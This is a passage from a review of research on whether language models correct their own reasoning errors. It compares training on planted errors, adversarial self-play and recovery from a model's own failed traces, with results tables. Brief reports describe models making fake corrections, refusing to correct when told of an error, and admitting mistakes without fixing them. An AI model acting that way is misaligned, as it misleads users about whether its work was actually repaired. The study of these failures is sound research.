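A model that redid every step would therefore repair 94% of the planted errors but only 57% of its own, even though it checked both equally. This explanation fits Tsui's finding that models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their natural errors, even when a user seemed to have written them.

A planted error might also be easier to notice because it looks out of place, though the evidence for this is weaker. Models are poor at detecting edits to their own traces, but von Recum and colleagues found that even a correct step written by another model could make them stop and check.

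### Teaching small models to admit planted errors

If planted errors are a good stand-in for natural ones, a model trained to correct them should get better at correcting its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They took the idea of training on planted errors from research on self-driving cars. One driving system that had learned only from good driving drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, because it had never learned to return to the middle of the lane. To fix this, its developers shifted the camera's position at random during training and taught the system to steer back.

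Wu and colleagues trained three small models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to multiply two random four-digit numbers or solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. For each model and task, they trained one version on correct traces only and another on a mixture in which 20% of the traces contained one to four planted errors.

In one example, the model has to multiply 1,234 by 5,678. One step is to add 9,872 and 86,380, which gives 96,252. The altered trace makes a carrying mistake and gives 106,252, followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct sum. The researchers masked the loss on the wrong step, so the model could see the error but learned to write only the admission and the correction.

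To make the planted errors realistic, the researchers first studied the mistakes that models made after training on correct traces. In multiplication, half of the errors they planted in addition steps were carrying mistakes, and most of the rest changed one or two digits. In Sudoku, half were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell when more than one digit still fit.

They then checked how well the planted multiplication errors matched natural ones. They took 100 faulty traces from each model, cut each one just before its first error, and had their program generate 10,000 wrong steps for that point. The model's exact error appeared at least once for 95.3% of Qwen2.5's traces, 99.0% of gemma-3's and 96.0% of Llama's. This is a weak test, since an error that the program generates once in 3,000 tries on average would appear at least once about 96% of the time. But the match was much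 closer for Qwen2.5, where the program gave the exact error a probability above 15% in 70% of traces. The researchers report no such check for Sudoku.

In the main test, the model that had trained on planted errors continued a trace cut right after its first error. The error counted as recognised if the next step was the admission, and as corrected if the step after that was right.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised (%) | Natural errors recognised (%) |
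|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100 | 78 |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |

The natural errors came from the version trained on correct traces, so they are a closely related model's errors, not the tested model's own. The scoring is also strict, because a model that detected the error two steps later would count as having missed it. Neither is likely to explain a fall from 94% to 8%.

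Qwen2.5 did much better on multiplication than the others. It corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, and it admitted another 38% of natural errors without fixing them. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it wrote the same wrong result again. Wu and colleagues write that a model that admits an error without fixing it almost always repeats it. Their figures don't support "almost always" for Qwen2.5, because exact repeats made up only about 15% of all natural errors, less than half of the 38% it admitted but didn't fix.

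*FoE* (2026), which studies how errors multiply within a trace, finds that reasoning models correct very few of their own errors by reflecting on them. When the researchers inserted a message to tell the models there was an error, the models often made a fake correction or refused to correct anything, especially in the later solutions within a trace.

Training on planted errors did little to improve accuracy. In multiplication, no model gained more than 5 points. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 and Llama gained about 10 points and gemma-3 gained nothing. Qwen2.5 recognised few natural errors in Sudoku, so much of its gain there probably came from something other than repair.

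### Why the practice did not carry over

Wu and colleagues first suspected that multiplication was a bad test because checking an answer is about as hard as computing it. They added Sudoku, where checking a move should be easier than finding one, but the failure remained, so they rejected this explanation. Checking a Sudoku move is slightly harder than it seems, though, because the model also has to notice when a digit breaks no rule but another digit would have fit too.

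The researchers conclude that the model learned to correct the errors they planted but not the ones it tends to make, which depend on the context. The planted errors covered nearly all the natural ones, but the coverage check looked only at what the errors were, starting from the exact step where a model had gone wrong. In training, the researchers planted errors at random steps, so the model mostly practised on steps it could already do. Qwen2.5's results fit this explanation well. When it redid a step it had no trouble with, it almost always got it right, but when it redid a step that a related model had failed, it usually got it wrong again.

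The results also fit the idea that a closer match between planted and natural errors helps models recognise the natural ones. The planted errors resembled Qwen2.5's multiplication mistakes more closely than gemma-3's, and Qwen2.5 recognised far more of its natural errors. But Qwen2.5 was also a specialised maths model, which alone could explain the difference.

The researchers also suggest, though they did not test this, that the model may have separate mechanisms for working out a step and for checking it, and may never have learned to use the check to change the step. That would explain why it can write "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeat the mistake. Making its output more random did not help it correct more errors, and giving the admission and correction more weight in training made no significant difference.

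### Reinforcement learning on planted errors

Wu and colleagues used only supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate written examples. Reinforcement learning on planted errors is much better at teaching a model to repair planted errors. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) had one model play two roles. As the "polluter", it rewrote part of a correct trace and earned a reward if the final answer came out wrong. As the "agent", it continued from the altered trace and earned a reward if the answer was right. Each altered passage was about a tenth of the trace, and the training used only problems that the model solved in four out of four attempts.

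At first the model almost never recovered, so it had almost no successes to learn from. The researchers therefore gave it the original passage alongside the altered one, had it write a short repair, and trained it to write the same repair when given only the altered passage. This raised Qwen3-4B's recovery rate to 98.2%, compared with 40.5% without the repairs. With repairs written by GPT-5, the rate was 61.4%. The model assigned GPT-5's wording a lower probability than its own, which the researchers think made those repairs harder to learn from.

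The table compares how often the model recovers from errors planted by GPT-5 with how often it successfully revises its own wrong solutions. GPT-5 was not used in this training. Both tests use GSM8K, and the figures are percentages before and after training.

| Model | Recovery from planted errors | Own wrong solutions fixed |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4 → 95.6 | 0.2 → 6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3 → 98.6 | 0.2 → 8.2 |
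| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 → 98.2 | 2.3 → 9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7 → 98.7 | 4.2 → 10.7 |

After training, the models recovered from nearly every planted error but fixed at most about a tenth of their own wrong solutions. Qwen3-4B's success rate at finding and explaining the first error in other people's solutions rose from 15.4% to 92.8% with training. But the trained model still got about 17 of every 100 ordinary problems wrong (82.9% accuracy), and fixing 9.3% of those would add fewer than two right answers.

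The two tests are not equally hard, because the first used only problems that the model reliably solved, while the second used only problems it had just failed. In the second test, the model also had to revise a finished solution rather than continue from unfinished work. Even so, the gap is what one would expect if recovery from planted errors depends mostly on being able to solve the problem.

The low scores before training may understate what the models can do. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered only 12.4% of the time in this study, but was right 87.6% of the time after a wrong step in von Recum and colleagues' much harder maths problems. GPT-5 wrote the passages in this study to mislead the model, which explains some of the difference. But Qwen3-4B also solved only 77.2% of ordinary GSM8K problems before training, compared with 96.0% in Phan and colleagues' study, so the set-up may have lowered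 the models' scores from the start. If so, the gains from training would look larger than they are.

### Starting from the model's own wrong openings

A more direct approach is to let a model go wrong by itself, keep the first part of the failed trace, and see whether it can still reach the right answer. Kim and colleagues used such openings for training because reinforcement learning stalls on problems that a model nearly always solves. The algorithm they used compares several attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when all of them succeed. If the success rate is p, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

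√(p × (1 − p))

This is 0.22 when p is 0.95 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5.

To find useful failures, researchers ran R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B 128 times on each of 7,500 competition problems. The model solved 2,147 of them 121 to 127 times. For each of these problems, the researchers took one failed trace, cut it at nine points from 10% to 90% of its length, and kept the opening from which the model's success rate was closest to 50%.

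They measured recovery on 131 MATH500 problems that each of the five compared models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Every model did worse when given more of its own wrong trace. Given the first 30%, the untrained model lost 12 points, and a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same nearly solved problems, without the wrong openings, lost 13.1. A version of the method that used less compute, cutting every failed trace in half instead of searching for the best point, lost only 3.3 points (from 52.9% to 49.6%), about half as much as the version that searched.

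Training on wrong openings therefore seems to help a model recover from its own bad starts, though the evidence is limited to one small model and to mathematics. A second round of training with new failures raised the benchmark average only from 44.5% to 45.0%.

The trained models' smaller gains from correct openings are mostly a matter of arithmetic. For any one problem, let p be the model's success rate from scratch, C its success rate after the opening of one of its right traces, and W its success rate after the opening of a wrong one. If every cut comes after the same number of tokens, then

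p = p × C + (1 − p) × W

because continuing from a randomly chosen opening is the same as generating the whole trace. If p is 0.5 and C is 0.7, W has to be 0.3. A model that loses less after its wrong openings must also gain less from its right ones, unless its overall success rate changes. The relation is only approximate here, since the researchers cut at a percentage of the trace's length.

The same arithmetic explains why losses from planted and natural errors mean different things. A model that checks its work could lose nothing after a planted error, but it would lose something after its own wrong openings unless those openings had no effect on the outcome.

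R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has been tested on both kinds of error. Its accuracy fell 12 points when it continued from the first 30% of its own wrong traces, and about 3 points when von Recum and colleagues planted a wrong step in its correct traces. These drops are hard to compare because the model could solve von Recum and colleagues' problems about 90% of the time, but those in the own-trace experiment only half the time. The faulty text was also longer in the own-trace experiment, although some of the openings may contain no error yet. A fair test would use the same problems for both kinds of error. An experimenter could find the step where one of the model's own traces goes wrong, let the model continue from there, and then repeat the run with a different wrong step planted in the same place. If the model recovered more often from the planted step, problem difficulty could not be the reason.

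### Where to cut a failed trace

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, looked for the point where a failing trace becomes hard to rescue. They took failed traces that Qwen3-4B had written for AIME 2026 problems, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the traces they show, the model usually succeeded after an early cut, but at some later point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

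Some of this drop comes from the token limit. The kept text and the continuation together could not exceed 8,192 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If a trace reached the limit and the researchers kept 90% of it, the model had only about 800 tokens left to detect the problem and finish.

They then tested ways to help the model recover. Adding "Wait", "Hmm", "Solve with a different way." or an unrelated word such as "Turtle" at the cut made little difference. The same text worked much better as a new message from the user. Chen, Su and colleagues similarly found that models reject a false claim more readily when a copy of it appears outside their own thoughts.

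To choose the cut automatically, the researchers trained a small network with about 130,000 parameters. It processes the failed trace through a frozen language model and picks a paragraph break. In training, it was rewarded when the reasoning model reached the right answer from that break. A second small network predicts which traces are wrong. The reasoning model stays unchanged throughout. At the cut, it receives a new user message, "Resolve this concisely."

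Across four models and six sets of maths problems, accuracy averaged 55.3% with 16 attempts per problem and one correction for each suspect trace, compared with 37.1% for the baseline of 32 ordinary attempts. Cutting traces at the chosen points also worked better than cutting them at random or starting again from scratch.

Much of the gain probably comes from getting the model to finish, though. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B's ordinary attempts averaged about 7,700 tokens, so many must have hit the limit before giving an answer. If the cut falls inside the thinking section, the researchers close that section before adding the message. For the DeepSeek model, they also start the new reply with an empty thinking section, so the model goes straight to its answer. In the printed example, the failed trace was stuck rechecking the same work. Even an empty user message improved accuracy.

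The table shows how many points the method gained over the baseline at different token limits.

| Model | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 24,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.1 | 5.3 | none |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9 | 5.0 | none |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 30.3 | 18.2 | 7.0 |

With triple the length limit, both Qwen3 models did at least as well without correction as with it. Jeon and colleagues had trained the cutting network only at the lowest limit, so one trained for longer traces might do better. Their results are more informative about traces that run too long than about traces with a wrong step.

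### Learning from failures without reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why reinforcement learning has been uniquely effective at teaching self-correction. They did not run any reinforcement learning, so their experiment can't show that it is necessary. Reinforcement learning differs from their method in more than one way. One difference is that the model learns from its own errors, but supervised training can use those errors too.

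In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained distilled versions of R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to recover from their own mistakes. Each model attempted 3,000 hard maths problems eight times each. The researchers cut the failed traces in half, sampled five new continuations from each first half, and kept those that reached the right answer. They then trained the model on these continuations, masking the loss on the first half so that it would not learn to repeat its mistakes. The baseline was the same model trained on an equal number (6,000) of its own fully correct traces. The table shows accuracy in percent.

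| Model and test | No extra training | Correct traces | Continuations of failed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 34.7 | 37.5 |
| 7B, Minerva | 37.6 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| 14B, Minerva | 43.8 | 47.4 | 50.7 |

Training with the failed traces helped more than training with the correct ones on all seven tests for both models, by 0.3 to 3.3 points. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, most of the improvement came from extra training with either kind of trace.

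The paper's larger claim is that this method keeps improving with more data, while training on correct traces stalls. When the training set grew from 8,000 to 10,000 examples, the 7-billion-parameter baseline fell from 35.3% to 30.0% on AIME 2025. The new method also fell, from 40.0% to 33.3%, when the data lacked a second round of examples built from failed recovery attempts. With that second round, it rose from 37.7% to 43.3%. These harder examples may therefore matter more than the presence of errors.

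In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues count phrases as evidence that their models learned to correct themselves, but they do not measure recovery itself. On AIME 2024, the trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the baseline. A model can write this without fixing anything, as Wu and colleagues' models did. Chen, Gao and colleagues also did not check whether the first half of a failed trace contained an error, so some of their training examples may contain no error to correct.

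Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, provide clearer evidence because a program checked every step. They also used 4×4 Sudoku. They first trained Qwen3-4B on correct solutions, then let it continue from partly solved puzzles while the program marked each move that broke a rule. Each failure became a training example in which the model goes back to an earlier grid and gives the reason. They repeated this over several rounds, without reinforcement learning.

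The model solved 65% of puzzles of mixed difficulty after training on correct solutions alone, and 82% after training on its own failures as well. On the hardest puzzles, it improved from 48% to 66%. The method also raised the success rate in Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, from 29% to 50%.

These results are much better than those of Wu and colleagues on the same kind of puzzle, probably in part because the model practiced on its own errors. A fresh copy of the model that trained once on all the collected data solved only 69% to 74% of the puzzles. The failures in that data came from earlier stages of another copy, so they matched the fresh copy's own mistakes less closely. But the fresh copy had also missed the repeated rounds of training.

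Two other differences matter. Qwen3-4B is larger than any model that Wu and colleagues trained, and when it decides to go back, the software deletes the failed steps and leaves only a short note about them. Wu and colleagues' models had to continue with the error still in view, where it was easy to copy. Qwen3-4B solved fewer puzzles without the note. Beresnev and colleagues also found that extra training on failures made the model better at choosing where to go back to but usually lowered the share of puzzles it solved, so finding the right place is only part of a repair.

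### Does the ability begin before reinforcement learning?

The first signs of self-correction appear during pre-training, when a model learns from large amounts of general text, before anyone trains it to follow instructions or reason. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) showed this by testing 40 snapshots of OLMo-2, a family of open models with published versions from many stages of pre-training. The snapshots came from models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

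DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o produced most of the planted errors by altering correct reasoning so that it led to a wrong answer. For natural errors, the researchers used each snapshot's own failed reasoning. They added "Wait," after both kinds of error and let the model continue. The tests covered six sets of problems in mathematics, programming, logic and general knowledge, for a total of 240 combinations of snapshot and problem set.

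The models corrected at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations and at least one of their own in 154. These counts are hard to compare because the sets of errors differ greatly in size. For GSM8K, there were 9,070 planted errors but only 68 to 140 of the models' own. A model that corrects 1% of errors is practically certain to correct at least one of 9,070, but has only about a 50% chance of correcting at least one of 68. The models' own errors also came only from questions that every snapshot of the same model size had answered wrongly, so they were much harder to correct.

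The trends during pre-training are more useful. For planted errors in GSM8K, accuracy rose steadily with pre-training compute (a correlation of 0.84 with its logarithm). For natural errors, the correlation was only 0.26, yet the models increasingly wrote that their own earlier reasoning was wrong (a correlation of 0.75). They learned to express doubt about their own errors well before they could fix many of them. Similarly, after Wu and colleagues' training, Qwen2.5 could express doubt about its multiplication errors but could not fix many of them.

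The researchers also tested what "Wait," does, by comparing it with no added text and with "Wait, I made a mistake". If e is the share of continuations in which the model openly addresses the error, they found that

accuracy with "Wait," = e × (accuracy when told of a mistake) + (1 − e) × (accuracy from silent recovery with no added text)

Even with no hint added, models recovered from more planted errors as pre-training went on. When a model acted on the hint word, it did about as well as if the text had included an explicit statement that there was a mistake; otherwise the word made no difference. The researchers tested this effect only on planted errors, so it may not hold for errors that models make themselves.

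Reinforcement learning therefore can't be the origin of self-correction, although it may greatly strengthen it. In Li and Goyal's training studies, reinforcement learning made small models much better at returning to their question. Supervised training can also strengthen self-correction. Tsui's fine-tuning on written traces greatly reduced one model's blind spot for planted errors. The methods with the best results on natural errors all used the model's own failures, some with reinforcement learning and some without. No one has yet trained the same model with and without reinforcement learning on the same set of its own errors, so we don't know whether reinforcement learning adds anything beyond the choice of errors.
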